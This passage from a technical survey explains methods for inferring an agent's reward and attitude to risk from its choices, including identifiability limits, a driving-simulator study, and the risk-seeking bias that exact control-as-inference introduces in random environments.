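With several environments, the total loss is the sum of the losses in each. In the choice between A and B, the linear utility has a loss of 1.4 − 1.35 = 0.05.

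To test a given utility, the CATY-UL algorithm estimates the transition probabilities by sampling the environment, and estimates the expert's return distribution from recorded trajectories. It then computes the best achievable expected utility, adding past reward to the state and rounding returns to a grid. It accepts the utility if the estimated loss is within a chosen tolerance. Given enough data and a limit on how steep utilities can be, it is very likely to classify correctly every utility whose loss differs from the tolerance by more than a small margin ε.

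TRACTOR-UL instead starts with a guess at the utility and adjusts it to fit the expert's behavior. At each step, it computes an optimal policy for the current guess and compares that policy's return distribution with the expert's. It raises the utility of returns that the expert gets more often than the policy does and lowers the utility of those the expert gets less often. It then makes the smallest correction needed to keep the utility increasing and not too steep. After many repetitions, it outputs the average of its guesses.

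In the example with A and B, suppose the first guess is a linear utility. The best policy under that guess chooses B. The expert chooses A, which has a 0.2 higher probability of giving 1, a 0.3 lower probability of giving 1.5, and a 0.1 higher probability of giving 2. With a step size of 0.5, U(1) rises from 1 to 1.1 and U(1.5) falls from 1.5 to 1.35, while the fixed scale keeps U(2) at 2. Under the new utility, A scores 1.315 and B scores 1.30, so the guess now matches the expert's choice.

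The loss is a maximum of linear functions of U minus another linear function, so it is convex and the search cannot get stuck at a poor local solution. But the search may return any member of the feasible set. For one participant in the study, a fitted utility was flat between €1,000 and €3,000. Few people are indifferent between those amounts, so the flat stretch probably reflects a lack of data about large returns.

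### The study of 15 participants

Lazzati and Metelli asked 15 members of their lab how they would act in a five-step task with four levels. At each step, a participant could choose to:

- stay at the current level and receive its basic pay, which was €0, €30, €100 or €500;
- receive nothing for a one-in-three chance of moving up a level;
- receive double pay, with a one-in-five chance of falling a level.

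Participants started at the €30 level. They knew all the probabilities and payments, and said what they would do in 33 combinations of level, step and money already earned. Ten of the 15 participants gave answers that depended on the money already earned. A policy based only on the level and step cannot reproduce those answers.

This shows that some people say they would take past reward into account, even in a small task, but it gives little idea of how common this is. Even if the participants were a random sample, 10 out of 15 would be compatible with a true share anywhere from about 38% to 88%. Lab members who understand decision processes are also an unusual group, and they described their choices instead of playing for money. Asking about the same situation with different earnings may have suggested to them that earnings should matter. Careless or inconsistent answers would also produce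 a dependence on past reward, so this dependence doesn't show that a person maximizes any fixed utility.

A further comparison used the same answers to test specific utilities, measuring each participant's loss under each one as a share of the best achievable expected utility. The average loss was 13% for the square root, 28% for linear utility and 45% for the square. Lazzati and Metelli take this as evidence that the square root describes the participants better than risk neutrality does.

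The measure favours concave utilities, however. Suppose a participant takes a sure €100 when a sure €400 is available. This is a mistake under any increasing utility and has nothing to do with risk, but the relative loss is 50% for square-root utility, 75% for linear utility and 94% for squared utility. No participant in the study produced the opposite ordering of the three utilities. The averages are therefore weak evidence of risk aversion.

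The researchers also measured each participant's utility with eight standard gambles over single payments. These utilities had an average loss of 22% in the five-step task, so answers about one-off gambles did not predict sequential choices well. For two participants, all four utilities had losses of at most 1%, which shows that choices in one environment may provide little information about a person's utility.

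### Risk envelopes and active choice of disturbances

In 2017, Majumdar and colleagues began a different line of work that assumes a coherent risk measure instead of a utility. The expert minimizes the worst-case expected cost over a set of distributions called the risk envelope. *Risk-sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Semi- and Non-Parametric Methods* (Singh, Lacotte and colleagues, 2017) extends this work. When the cost is known, the observer knows how actions and random disturbances affect the outcome and tries to recover the envelope by watching the expert make single decisions.

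For example, suppose a driver chooses how hard to brake, on a scale u from 0 to 1. The cost is (1 − u)² if the car ahead brakes and u² if it does not. If she assigns a single probability v to the car ahead braking, her best choice is u = v. Suppose she chooses u = 0.3. If her envelope contained a probability above 0.3, she could lower her worst-case expected cost by braking harder. The observer can therefore rule out any envelope that contains a probability above 0.3.

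Singh and colleagues begin with all possible distributions and remove some in this way after each demonstration by solving a linear program. If the expert acts optimally, the remaining set always contains the true envelope. They prove that this set eventually predicts the expert's action in every state of the region if the demonstrations come from a dense set of states and the cost is strictly convex. In a simulation with three disturbances, about 20 demonstrations were enough to approximate the envelope closely.

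The result may not separate a driver's risk attitude from their beliefs about probability. If the true chance of braking is 10%, a driver who knows this and uses CVaR at α = ⅓ chooses u = 0.3, but so does a risk-neutral driver who believes the chance is 30%. Singh and colleagues deliberately combine aversion to risk with aversion to unknown probabilities. They also tested their approach on ten people in a driving simulator, but in that test they had to infer the cost as well.

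Observing the same decision again adds no information, because it rules out the same distributions. *Active Learning for Risk-Sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2019) therefore lets the learner influence which disturbance comes next. A robot working with a person can often do this, since its own actions are the main disturbance. The learner predicts the costs the person's next decision would involve under each possible disturbance, and favours disturbances likely to rule out distributions in a new direction. In experiments, this narrowed the envelope faster and more reliably than random disturbances did.

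The method assumes a known cost and an expert who does not know the disturbance probabilities. If she notices that the robot makes some disturbances more common, her expectations may change, which would also change the envelope the robot is measuring.

### Interactive questions

In *Eliciting Risk Aversion with Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Interactive Questioning* (Cheng, Coache and Jaimungal, 2023), the learner fully controls the transition probabilities. It has a finite list of candidate risk attitudes, designs an environment, sees the agent's optimal action or policy, and uses it to design the next environment. Each candidate consists of a weighted average of CVaR at different levels, a cost function and, in endless tasks, a discount factor. If outcomes are amounts of money lost, the cost function is known and the learner only has to infer the risk measure.

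Suppose an agent maximizes CVaR at either α = 0.5 or α = 0.9, and we want to infer which from its choices. The coin flip for 11 or 0 is worth 0 at α = 0.5 and 4.89 at α = 0.9, so the agent prefers a sure 5 to the flip in both cases, and that choice doesn't help us. If the sure amount is 2 instead, the agent takes it at α = 0.5 but takes the flip at α = 0.9, so we can tell which α it uses.

Cheng and colleagues prove, under technical conditions, that for any two different candidates, some environment separates them. After each answer, their algorithm reduces each candidate's weight according to its regret, which is how much worse the agent's choice was than the best choice under that candidate. If the agent takes the flip over a sure 2, the regret is 2 for α = 0.5 and 0 for α = 0.9. A single mistaken answer therefore need not eliminate the true candidate.

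With randomly designed questions, the weight concentrates on the true candidate as the number of questions grows. In simulations, it concentrated much faster with well-designed questions. The proof assumes that the true attitude is among the candidates, but a real investor's attitude may match none of them.

### Fitting noisy choices by gradient descent

*Inverse Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (Ratliff and Mazumdar, 2017) allows the agent to make mistakes. At each step the agent compares what it gets with what it expected, and a value function determines how much gains and losses count. The paper uses the entropic form of this function and forms from prospect theory, a psychological theory in which people typically weigh losses more heavily than gains. The observer knows the reward and transition probabilities, chooses a family of value functions, and adjusts its parameters by gradient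 descent to make the observed actions as likely as possible.

For example, suppose losses count twice as much as gains. The agent's value z for the flip between 11 and 0 then satisfies

½ · (11 − z) = ½ · 2z,

so z = 3.67. A certain outcome is worth exactly its own amount, whatever the weight on losses. Deterministic environments therefore reveal nothing about risk attitude in this model either, even though the agent's choices are noisy.

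The log-odds of choosing one action over another equal b times the difference in their values. If b = 1, the agent picks the flip over a sure 5 about 21% of the time. An observer who wrongly assumes b = 4 would infer from the same frequency that the agent values the flip at 4.67 and counts losses only 1.36 times as much as gains. The method can estimate b too, but the experiments fix it at 4.

| Approach | What the observer sees | What the observer knows | What the observer recovers |
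|---|---|---|---|
| Utility of the return | Trajectories in one or more environments | Reward; samples of transitions on request | A fitting utility, or whether a given one fits |
| Risk envelope | States and actions | Cost, dynamics and possible disturbances | A set that contains the envelope |
| Active disturbances | Actions after disturbances chosen by the learner | As for the risk envelope | The same kind of set, from fewer demonstrations |
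| Interactive questions | Optimal choices in designed environments | A finite list that contains the truth | The true candidate |
| Gradient method | States and noisy actions | Reward, transitions and family of value functions | Parameters of the value function |

Ratliff and Mazumdar first tested their method on simulated agents in a grid. They compared the agent's action probabilities with the fitted ones using total variation distance, which is 0 when two distributions are identical and 1 when they have no action in common. With 1,000 trajectories and the correct family of value functions, the average distance was at most 0.047. When they fitted an entropic function to an agent that followed prospect theory, the average distance was 0.054, compared with 0.015 for the correct family. The error fell roughly as one over the square root of the number of trajectories.

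These distances measure how well the method predicts behaviour. Different parameters can produce nearly the same behaviour, so a small distance does not prove that the method has found the agent's attitude to risk.

Their other test models a passenger in Washington, D.C., who decides whether to take a ride now or wait for a lower price. The prices and travel times come from real data, and the fitted policies were again close to the true ones, with average distances of at most 0.013. But the passengers were simulated, so the test provides no evidence about the risk attitudes of real passengers.

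## Inferring reward and risk attitude together

An observer often knows neither an agent's reward nor its attitude to risk, and has to infer both from the agent's choices. Lazzati and Metelli call this the most interesting and challenging version of the problem, but leave it aside. Choices cannot fully determine both, because different combinations of reward and risk attitude can produce the same behaviour in every environment.

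### Ties that no behaviour can break

Suppose an agent has exponential utility with reward R and risk parameter β. A second agent has reward cR, for some positive c, and risk parameter β/c. Since

exp(−(β/c) · cG) = exp(−βG),

both agents give every trajectory the same utility and rank all policies in the same order. An agent with rewards of 11, 5 and 0 and β = 0.1 is therefore indistinguishable from one with rewards of 110, 50 and 0 and β = 0.01. Behaviour can reveal the product βR, but not β or R alone.

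Mistakes don't necessarily help an observer tell the two agents apart. Suppose the log-odds of choosing one option over another are b times the difference in their certainty equivalents. The second agent's certainty equivalents are c times as large, so it has the same error rates if its sensitivity is b/c. An observer can infer c from the errors only if they already know b.

The variance penalty λ likewise can't be inferred separately from the scale of the rewards. For a CVaR agent, that scale can't be inferred from behavior at all, whatever α is.

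An agent with a general utility U maximizes E[U(G)], so its behaviour depends only on the composite utility U(G), which assigns one number to each trajectory. Two pairs of reward and utility therefore produce the same behaviour if their composites are equal up to a positive affine transformation. In a tree-shaped environment, a risk-neutral agent with a suitable reward can match the behaviour produced by any U, so an observer who sees behaviour only in that environment cannot rule out risk neutrality.

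If the observer doesn't know how the agent discounts, it can also be impossible to tell whether the agent is risk-averse. With nonnegative, undiscounted rewards, an agent with exponential utility behaves in every environment like a risk-neutral agent with a different reward and a discount that varies between transitions. To detect exponential risk aversion, the observer has to restrict the possible discounts, for instance by assuming that the discount is the same for all transitions.

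Without restrictions on how the agent makes decisions, even the sign of the reward is unclear, because an agent that minimizes expected return under −R acts like one that maximizes it under R. Skalse and Abate credit Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) with several impossibility theorems for learning a reward and a model of the agent's decision-making from the same data. Even if the learner prefers simple explanations, some degenerate ones are always available. Assuming that U is increasing rules out the agent that minimizes return, but not the other combinations of reward and decision-making that explain the same behavior.

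### Using sums of rewards to break a tie

Suppose an agent can collect red and blue tokens, and we don't know what either is worth to it. It first chooses between a blue token for sure and a coin flip for a red token or nothing, and takes the blue. The agent might have square-root utility and rewards of 11 for red, 5 for blue and 0 for nothing. Or it might be risk-neutral, with rewards of 3.32, 2.24 and 0. Both explanations predict the same choices whatever the chance of red, so observing more choices about single tokens won't show which is right.

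The agent now faces a two-step task with no discounting or randomness. It can collect either two blue tokens, or a red token and then nothing.

| Explanation | Sure blue | Flip for red or nothing | Two blues | Red, then nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square-root utility; rewards 11, 5, 0 | 2.24 | 1.66 | 3.16 | 3.32 |
| Risk-neutral; rewards 3.32, 2.24, 0 | 2.24 | 1.66 | 4.47 | 3.32 |

If the agent takes the red token, this rules out risk neutrality, whatever the rewards are. Let a, b and z be the rewards for red, blue and nothing, and suppose the agent strictly prefers the option it takes each time. For a risk-neutral agent, the first choice means that b is above (a + z)/2 and the second means that it is below. A convex utility is also ruled out, because the second choice puts b below (a + z)/2, and a convex utility would then rank the flip above the sure blue. The two choices therefore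 show some risk aversion, even though we know none of the rewards.

The second task helps because it shows how the rewards add up, although it is deterministic and would give us no information about U if we already knew the rewards. With more comparisons of this kind, we can measure the rewards against each other. For example, an agent that is indifferent between 11 blue tokens and 5 red ones followed by 6 steps of nothing must value blue at 5/11 of the way from nothing to red. We can then infer U from the agent's risky choices.

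This works only if a blue token is worth the same in both tasks. If a second blue token can have a different reward from the first, the tie returns. The discount also matters. At γ = 0.9, if receiving nothing is worth 0, the second choice shows only that 1.9b is less than a. A risk-neutral agent that values blue at 0.51 times red would then make both choices.

Skalse and Abate proved earlier that, in endless tasks with a fixed discount of at least 0.5, two reward functions that order all trajectories the same way have returns related by a positive affine change. An increasing U preserves the order of returns, so the composite determines the return up to a choice of unit and zero point, and U follows once we have chosen them. But the theorem needs comparisons between all sequences of states and actions, including those that a given environment makes impossible, so a single environment will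 usually not provide all of them.

### Fixing the unit and the zero point

The remaining choice of unit and zero point affects the standard measures of risk aversion. The table describes the same square-root agent in three ways and gives its risk aversion at the return from one blue token.

| Description | Return from blue | Utility | Absolute risk aversion | Relative risk aversion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
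| Original | 5 | √x | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| All rewards multiplied by 10 | 50 | √x | 0.01 | 0.5 |
| 20 added to every return | 25 | √(x − 20) | 0.1 | 2.5 |

Two known returns fix both the unit and the zero point. If we know that receiving nothing has a reward of 0, one other known reward is enough. For an agent with exponential utility, we need only the unit to find β. If we infer from its choices that βR is 0.5 for a blue token, and we know that the token's reward is 5, then β = 0.1. For power utility, we need only the zero point to find the exponent, because the exponent does not depend on the unit.

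Potential shaping also leaves the reward ambiguous for risk-neutral methods. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) states that, however rich the data, behaviour determines a reward for states and actions only up to a potential, even when the transition probabilities and discount are known. Economists often remove this ambiguity by fixing the reward of one action in every state.

Fixing one action's reward by convention is harmless for an agent that maximizes expected return, but not for one that is averse to risk. When the reward depends only on the state and action, shaping has to use the average potential of the next state. The shaping terms then no longer cancel along each trajectory, so they can add risk to the returns or remove it. If we estimate a risk attitude after fixing the reward this way, the estimate may depend on the convention.

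### What each kind of data reveals

Skalse and colleagues worked out what various kinds of data reveal about a reward when the utility of a trajectory is its return. Replacing G with U(G) in their setting shows which data also carry information about risk:

| Data | What they reveal about the composite U(G) | What they reveal about U if the reward is known |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal actions in one environment | That no available policy has a higher expected composite | Limits on U, or nothing if the environment is deterministic |
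| Error-free comparisons of definite trajectories | Its order | Nothing |
| Choices between all lotteries over trajectories | Its values, up to positive affine change | U at every return that some trajectory has, up to the same change |

Two recordings of an agent's behaviour are definite trajectories, so a cautious person and a reckless one with the same reward give identical answers when comparing them, if neither makes mistakes. Their answers differ when we ask them to choose between one recording for certain and a coin flip between two others.

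Noisy comparisons are harder to interpret. Suppose a person's error rates place the middle of three trajectories 67% of the way from the worst to the best. If her errors depend on differences in return, the middle return is 67% of the way up. If they depend on differences in utility, the middle return may be only 45% of the way up, with a concave utility function that maps 45% in return to 67% in utility. Both explanations fit the comparisons equally well, so we can't determine from them which is right.

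In *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) combine different kinds of data by treating each piece of feedback as the set of rewards that fit it, then keeping the rewards that lie in every set. They also introduce comparisons between policies, in which a person says which of two other agents behaves better. In a random environment, this is a choice between lotteries, so it can provide information about the person's risk attitude.

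If several explanations still fit, they recommend the option with the smallest worst-case loss. Their method covers uncertainty about the reward alone, but the idea also applies to the tokens. Suppose we have seen only the agent's first choice and must pick two blues or a red on its behalf. Picking two blues loses about 5% of the best available utility if the square-root explanation is true, while picking the red loses about 26% if the risk-neutral one is true. If these are the only two explanations, we should pick two blues.

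### Joint inference in a driving simulator

Singh and colleagues tried to infer both a person's costs and a coherent risk measure. They wrote the cost as a weighted sum of known features, such as the distance to another car, with unknown weights. Multiplying all costs by the same positive number doesn't change how a coherent measure ranks choices, so they could require the weights to add up to 1 without loss of generality.

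For single decisions, the difficulty is that the unknown weights multiply the unknown probabilities in the risk envelope. They replace each product with a new variable, which turns the problem into a linear program. For example, probabilities of 0.3 and 0.7 and weights of 0.4 and 0.6 give four products:

| | Weight 0.4 | Weight 0.6 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability 0.3 | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.3 |
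| Probability 0.7 | 0.28 | 0.42 | 0.7 |
| Sum | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1 |

The sums recover both sets of numbers. But the linear program also allows tables that are not products, such as one with rows (0.3, 0) and (0.1, 0.6), which has the same sums. The recovery is therefore approximate. In a simulation with 200 demonstrations, the estimated weights were tightly clustered near the true ones.

This method becomes intractable when decisions span several steps, so the driving study used maximum likelihood instead, with a nested risk measure and a model of the driver that allows for mistakes. Ten participants used a steering wheel and pedals to follow a car as closely as possible without hitting it. Every 1.5 seconds the lead car did nothing, accelerated or braked, each with probability 0.3, or changed lanes with probability 0.1. Participants knew the four manoeuvres but not their probabilities. After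 about a minute of practice, they drove for a minute to provide training data and another minute to test the predictions.

The comparison model was risk-neutral and used the true probabilities. The risk-sensitive model predicted the distance between the cars better for all ten participants, with errors 2.6% to 22% smaller and about 11% smaller on average. The improvement was largest for a participant who stayed about six car lengths behind, and smallest for one who seemed risk-neutral and stayed about three car lengths behind.

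For the most cautious driver, the inferred envelope gave braking a probability between about 0.5 and 0.85, which excludes the true value of 0.3. The envelope of a risk-averse driver who knows the true odds must include them, so risk aversion alone cannot explain this driver's behaviour. The driver may have overestimated how often the other car would brake. A risk-neutral model that also learned the driver's beliefs would have been a fairer comparison, and might have closed part of the gap.

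The estimated weights show how the assumption of risk neutrality affects the inferred cost. These are the four features that mattered most for following distance, for the cautious driver and for another who often braked early:

| Cost feature | Cautious driver, risk-sensitive | Cautious driver, risk-neutral | Early braker, risk-sensitive | Early braker, risk-neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Being too close | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.19 |
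| Falling far behind | 0.52 | 0.56 | 0.64 | 0.23 |
| Difference in speed | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.19 | 0.32 |
| Jerky acceleration | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.06 | 0.06 |

The risk-neutral model attributes the early braker's caution to a stronger dislike of being close and a much weaker dislike of falling behind. For the cautious driver, the weights hardly change, and the risk-neutral model predicts less well. Nobody knows the drivers' true weights, so the study can compare how well the models predict but can't establish which weights are right.

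### Risk and time in economics

Economists have studied a similar problem since the 1980s under the name dynamic discrete choice. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, compare it with inverse reinforcement learning. Both fields usually assume that people maximize an expected sum of rewards, and in both, several reward functions can explain the same behaviour.

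Rust's 1987 model describes how Harold Zuercher, a manager, decided when to replace the engines in a fleet of buses. Replacing an engine has a large immediate cost, while keeping it leads to higher maintenance costs. Rust assumed that Zuercher was risk-neutral. In *Did Harold Zuercher Have Time-Separable Preferences?*, Lu, Luo and colleagues (2024) use Rust's data to estimate Zuercher's payoffs and risk attitude together.

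In the usual model with a concave reward at each step, one curve determines both how much a person dislikes risk and how much they dislike payoffs that vary from month to month. Lu and colleagues use exponential functions with a separate parameter for each. If the two parameters are equal, their model reduces to the usual one, and if both also approach 0, it reduces to Rust's.

The data rejected equal parameters. The usual model overestimated Zuercher's risk parameter and underestimated the maintenance cost per mile. Lu and colleagues also calculated the guaranteed monthly payment that would leave him indifferent if a subsidy programme removed the uncertainty about mileage, which was $120 in the general model and $61.60 in the usual one. Neither model assumes risk neutrality, so a wrong assumption about time can by itself distort an estimated risk attitude.

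The method assumes a known discount and particular functional forms, and the paper leaves identification to future research. The general model's better fit is evidence against the usual model, but it does not show that only one combination of payoffs and risk attitude fits the data.

Separating risk attitude from time preference also requires giving up criteria that depend only on the return distribution. *A Smoothed GMM for Dynamic Quantile Preferences Estimation* (2026) notes that the separation is possible only if people care when uncertainty resolves. It studies people who evaluate risky prospects by a quantile, such as the median, instead of a mean.

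Quantiles have an advantage when rewards are unknown. Applying an increasing utility U does not change which outcome is at a given quantile, so the curvature of U has no effect on choices between one-off lotteries. Suppose an agent judges lotteries by their 25th percentile, and we know only that it prefers red to blue and blue to nothing. It will switch from a sure blue to a gamble on red when the chance of nothing falls below 25%. We can learn its risk attitude from this threshold without knowing the size of any reward. However, such an agent ignores how bad the outcomes below its quantile are.

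### What a risk-neutral method infers from a risk-averse agent

A method that assumes risk neutrality has to explain caution through the reward. Suppose we apply such a method to the square-root agent's choices between single tokens at many different odds. It will estimate that blue is worth 67% as much as red, when the true figure is 45%. This estimate fits every observed choice, but it leads the method to predict that the agent will take two blues in the two-step task, when the agent actually takes the red.

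The error can also appear when only the odds change. Suppose an agent with an entropic criterion and β = 0.1 chooses between a sure 5 and a coin flip for 11 or 0. It values the flip at 4.06, and if its log-odds of taking the flip equal the difference in value, it does so about 28% of the time. A risk-neutral method that knows the sure reward is 5 infers a mean of 4.06 for the flip, and might explain this with a prize of 8.12 instead of 11. If the chance of the prize then rises to 60%, the inferred mean becomes 4.87, and the method predicts that the agent will take the sure 5 more often than not. But the agent values the new gamble at 5.11, so it takes the gamble more often than not.

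Skalse and Abate proved how far an agent may depart from a method's assumptions before the method can infer a wrong reward, even with unlimited data. They did not study risk aversion by name, but their theorems apply to it:

| Assumption about the agent | When the inferred reward has the right optimal policies | When it has the right policy order |
|---|---|---|
| Always acts optimally | Only if the assumption is exactly right | Never guaranteed |
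| Makes mistakes, with log-odds proportional to differences in optimal Q-values | If the agent takes the actions with the highest expected return most often | Only if the method is wrong about nothing except how noisy the agent is |

A noisy agent that usually takes the sure 5 over the flip fails even the weaker condition, because the flip has the higher mean. At β = 0.01 the agent would usually take the flip and satisfy the condition in this example. But the theorem requires the condition to hold for every reward function, and multiplying the rewards by 10 has the same effect on the agent's risk attitude as raising β to 0.1. So no positive β is small enough for a general guarantee.

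These theorems concern exact agreement, and a small departure from risk neutrality may still yield a reward that is good enough in practice. Skalse and Abate report that Chan and colleagues (2021) found large errors in inferred rewards when the assumed model of behaviour was wrong, but that the errors shrank as the model improved.

A method that allows for risk does not help much if it has to assume the expert's risk attitude. In *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Zhao and Wu (2025) learn a full distribution for each reward from demonstrations. They look for rewards under which the expert's return distribution is at least as good as the learner's for every increasing utility function. This requires the expert to be at least as likely as the learner to exceed any given return.

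A sure 5 fails this requirement against a coin flip for 11 or 0, because only the flip can return more than 5. Wu and colleagues measure the violation as the area between the two cumulative distributions where the requirement fails, which here is ½ · (11 − 5) = 3. Lowering the 11 to 5 would reduce the violation to 0, but it would explain the expert's caution by removing the prize the expert turned down. They train the learner's policy with a risk measure chosen in advance, by default CVaR at α = 0.05. The method therefore recovers rewards under an assumed attitude to risk rather than estimating the expert's.

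## Risk-seeking hidden in control as inference

Control as inference works in the opposite direction from inverse reinforcement learning. We start from a reward, assume that the agent succeeded, and infer which actions it probably took. The agent then takes those actions. In a random environment, the simplest version produces a risk-seeking agent, even though the designer never chose an attitude to risk.

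### Inferring actions from success

*Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (Levine, 2018) gives each step of a task a label, "optimal" or "not optimal". The probability of "optimal" is exp(r), where r is the reward for that step. A probability cannot exceed 1, so rewards must be at most 0. In tasks of fixed length, a designer can ensure this by subtracting the largest reward from every reward. The subtraction cancels later, so the examples below leave it out.

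Let "success" mean that every step is optimal. Its probability is the product of the exp(r) terms, which is exp(G). By Bayes' rule,

P(trajectory | success) ∝ P(trajectory) · exp(G).

Here P(trajectory) combines the environment's transition probabilities with a prior over actions, usually uniform. In each state, the agent chooses an action with the probability that a successful agent would have taken it.

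We can compute these probabilities backwards from the end of the task. Let exp Q(s, a) be the probability that all remaining steps are optimal after action a in state s, and exp V(s) the same probability before the agent has chosen an action. Then

exp Q(s, a) = exp r(s, a) · E[exp V(S′)],

and taking logarithms gives

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + ln E[exp V(S′)].

Control as inference replaces E[V(S′)], the last term of the ordinary Bellman equation, with ln E[exp V(S′)]. This is the entropic criterion with β = −1, which is risk-seeking.

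The effect is large. A 1% chance of 11, and otherwise 0, has a mean of 0.11, but its value here is

ln(0.99 + 0.01 · e¹¹) ≈ 6.40.

The gamble has a higher value than a sure 5. The agent chooses actions with probability proportional to exp Q, so it takes the gamble 80% of the time. The agent's average return is about 1.08, although it could have had 5 every time. The sure 5 would have the higher value only if the chance of 11 were below about 0.25%.

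A chance p of a return x is worth at least x − ln(1/p), whatever happens otherwise. A one-in-a-million chance of a return is therefore worth at most 13.8 less than the return itself. Losses barely lower the value, so an even chance of 11 or −1,000 is worth 10.3. Levine warns that an agent with this objective may take extremely risky actions as long as they have some chance of a high reward.

### Choosing one's luck

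The cause is that conditioning on success changes the probabilities of next states as well as those of actions:

P(s′ | s, a, success) ∝ P(s′ | s, a) · exp V(s′).

Among successful runs that include the 1% gamble, the gamble paid 11 in 99.8% of cases. The agent values the gamble as if it could choose its luck. The entropic criterion's link to relative entropy makes this precise, because for β = −1 the value of a gamble is

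max_q { E_q[G] − KL(q‖p) }.

Raising the chance of a reward of 11 from 1% to 99.8% increases the mean to 10.98 but incurs a penalty of 4.59, which leaves 6.40. Levine similarly describes the problem as assuming that the agent controls the dynamics, subject to a penalty for departing from the true ones.

If we learn that a run succeeded, we are right to infer that the agent probably gambled and won. But this inference is a bad guide to action because the next agent to gamble still has a 99% chance of losing.

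Discounting can make the bias worse. Levine represents a discount γ as a chance of 1 − γ that the task ends after each step. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 11 that arrives after 20 steps has an expected value of 1.34. Exact inference gives it a value of 8.89, because a run that earns the reward must have lasted all 20 steps.

In a deterministic environment, each action has only one possible next state, so ln E[exp V(S′)] equals V(s′) and the bias disappears.

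### Holding the dynamics fixed

The remedy is to let the agent change its policy but not the environment. Variational inference approximates a distribution by the closest member of a restricted family. Here the family contains only distributions that some policy π could really produce:

q(trajectory) = P(s₁) · Π π(a | s) · P(s′ | s, a).

The distribution we want to approximate is proportional to

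P(s₁) · Π P(s′ | s, a) · exp(G).

Dividing the first expression by the second cancels the starting and transition probabilities. The relative entropy between the two distributions is therefore

E_q[Σ ln π(a | s) − G] + constant,

and minimizing it means maximizing

E[G] + E[Σ −ln π(a | s)].

The added term is the policy's total entropy, which measures how random its choices are. This is the maximum-entropy objective, which soft actor-critic also uses. Solving it backwards gives

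Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + E[V(S′)],

V(s) = ln Σ exp Q(s, a), summed over actions,

π(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a) − V(s)).

The correction restores the ordinary expectation over next states. The 1% gamble is again worth 0.11, and the agent takes it 0.7% of the time. Levine calls the correction a little unsatisfying because it abandons exact inference. In a random environment, the approximation usually cannot be perfect because no policy can produce the lucky transitions that successful runs contain.

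Many versions divide the reward by a temperature τ, so that the probability of "optimal" is exp(r/τ). In the corrected method, a low temperature brings the agent close to ordinary reinforcement learning. With exact inference it does the opposite, because β is then −1/τ:

| Temperature τ | Value of the gamble, exact | Chance of gambling, exact | Value of the gamble, corrected | Chance of gambling, corrected |
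|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.20 | 38% | 0.11 | 38% |
| 1 | 6.40 | 80% | 0.11 | 0.7% |
| 0.1 | 10.54 | almost 100% | 0.11 | almost 0% |

At a high temperature, the two methods agree only because both choose actions almost at random. No temperature makes exact inference risk-neutral while still strongly favoring some actions over others.

### A test for the bias

Skalse and colleagues found that the reward changes that leave the corrected policy the same at a given temperature are exactly next-state redistribution and potential shaping. Both are harmless for the same reasons as under expected return.

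Scaling the rewards can change the optimal policy. Multiplying them by c > 1 has the same effect on the policy as dividing the temperature by c, so it makes the policy less random. It can also change which states the agent prefers. Suppose one state offers ten actions worth 5 each and another offers a single action worth 6. At τ = 1, the first state has a value of 5 + ln 10 ≈ 7.3 and the second has a value of 6, so the agent prefers the first. If all rewards are ten times as large, the values are 52.3 and 60, and the agent prefers the second.

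| Change to the reward, at a fixed temperature | Optimal policies for expected return | Corrected policy | Exact-inference policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiply by c above 0 | same | can change | can change |
| Potential shaping | same | same | same, without discounting |
| Redistribute over next states | same | same | can change |

A programmer can tell the two methods apart by redistributing reward, which changes the exact-inference agent's choices but not the corrected agent's. Offered a sure 5 or the earlier gamble on 11 or 0 at τ = 1, the exact-inference agent chooses the gamble 99.5% of the time. Replacing both of the gamble's rewards with 5.5 lowers that to 62%. The corrected agent chooses the gamble 62% of the time before and after the change. The test requires a random environment, because redistribution changes neither agent's choices in a deterministic one.

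### One parameter for the attitude to risk

A designer may want some aversion to risk instead of neutrality. Ito and Kashima (2024), in *Risk-Sensitive Control as Inference with Rényi Divergence*, obtain it by changing how they measure the distance between the two distributions. Rényi divergence is a family of measures that includes relative entropy as a limiting case:

D(q‖p) = (1/β) ln E_q[(q/p)^β].

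They keep the dynamics fixed and minimize this divergence. The transition probabilities cancel as before, which leaves the problem of maximizing

−(1/β) ln E[exp(−β(G − Σ ln π(a | s)))].

This is the entropic criterion applied to the return plus a bonus for unlikely actions. (Their symbol for the parameter is η, and they minimize costs.) The rule for choosing actions is the same as in the corrected method, and only the treatment of the next state changes:

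Q(s, a) = r(s, a) − (1/β) ln E[exp(−βV(S′))].

For the coin flip between 11 and 0 against a sure 5, the parameter has the following effect:

| β | Value of the flip | Chance of taking the flip |
|---|---|---|
| −1 (exact inference) | 10.31 | 99.5% |
| −0.5 | 9.62 | 99% |
| 0 (maximum entropy) | 5.5 | 62% |
| 0.1 | 4.06 | 28% |
| 1 | 0.69 | 1.3% |

The derivation requires β above −1, and exact inference is the limit as β approaches −1. According to Ito and Kashima, researchers had not previously known which objective the exact-inference policy optimizes in a random environment.

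They also prove that in a deterministic environment the best policy is the same for every β, even though that policy is random and its return varies from run to run. Under the best policy, the bonus −ln π(a | s) equals V(s) − Q(s, a), so an action with a lower value earns a larger bonus that exactly makes up the difference. Every trajectory from a given start therefore has the same total of return and bonus. Because that total carries no risk, β has no effect on which policy is best.

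Ito and Kashima adapted soft actor-critic to this objective and trained it to control a simulated pendulum of length 1. They tested the policies on pendulums of length 1.25 and 1.5 without retraining. Performance during training was similar for all values of β, but policies trained with a larger β had a smaller drop in performance on the longer pendulums. At β = 0.02, the distribution of costs barely changed. Standard soft actor-critic produced a second cluster of episodes with very high costs at length 1.5, and risk-seeking policies were even less robust.

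This is weak evidence about attitudes to risk. The researchers tested one selected policy for each β. The pendulum's motion is also deterministic once an episode has started, so by their theorem all values of β share the same optimal policy, and the differences must come from how training approximates it. Learning failed when β was above 0.03 or below −0.03, so the successful results are all far from β = −1, the value that corresponds to exact inference.

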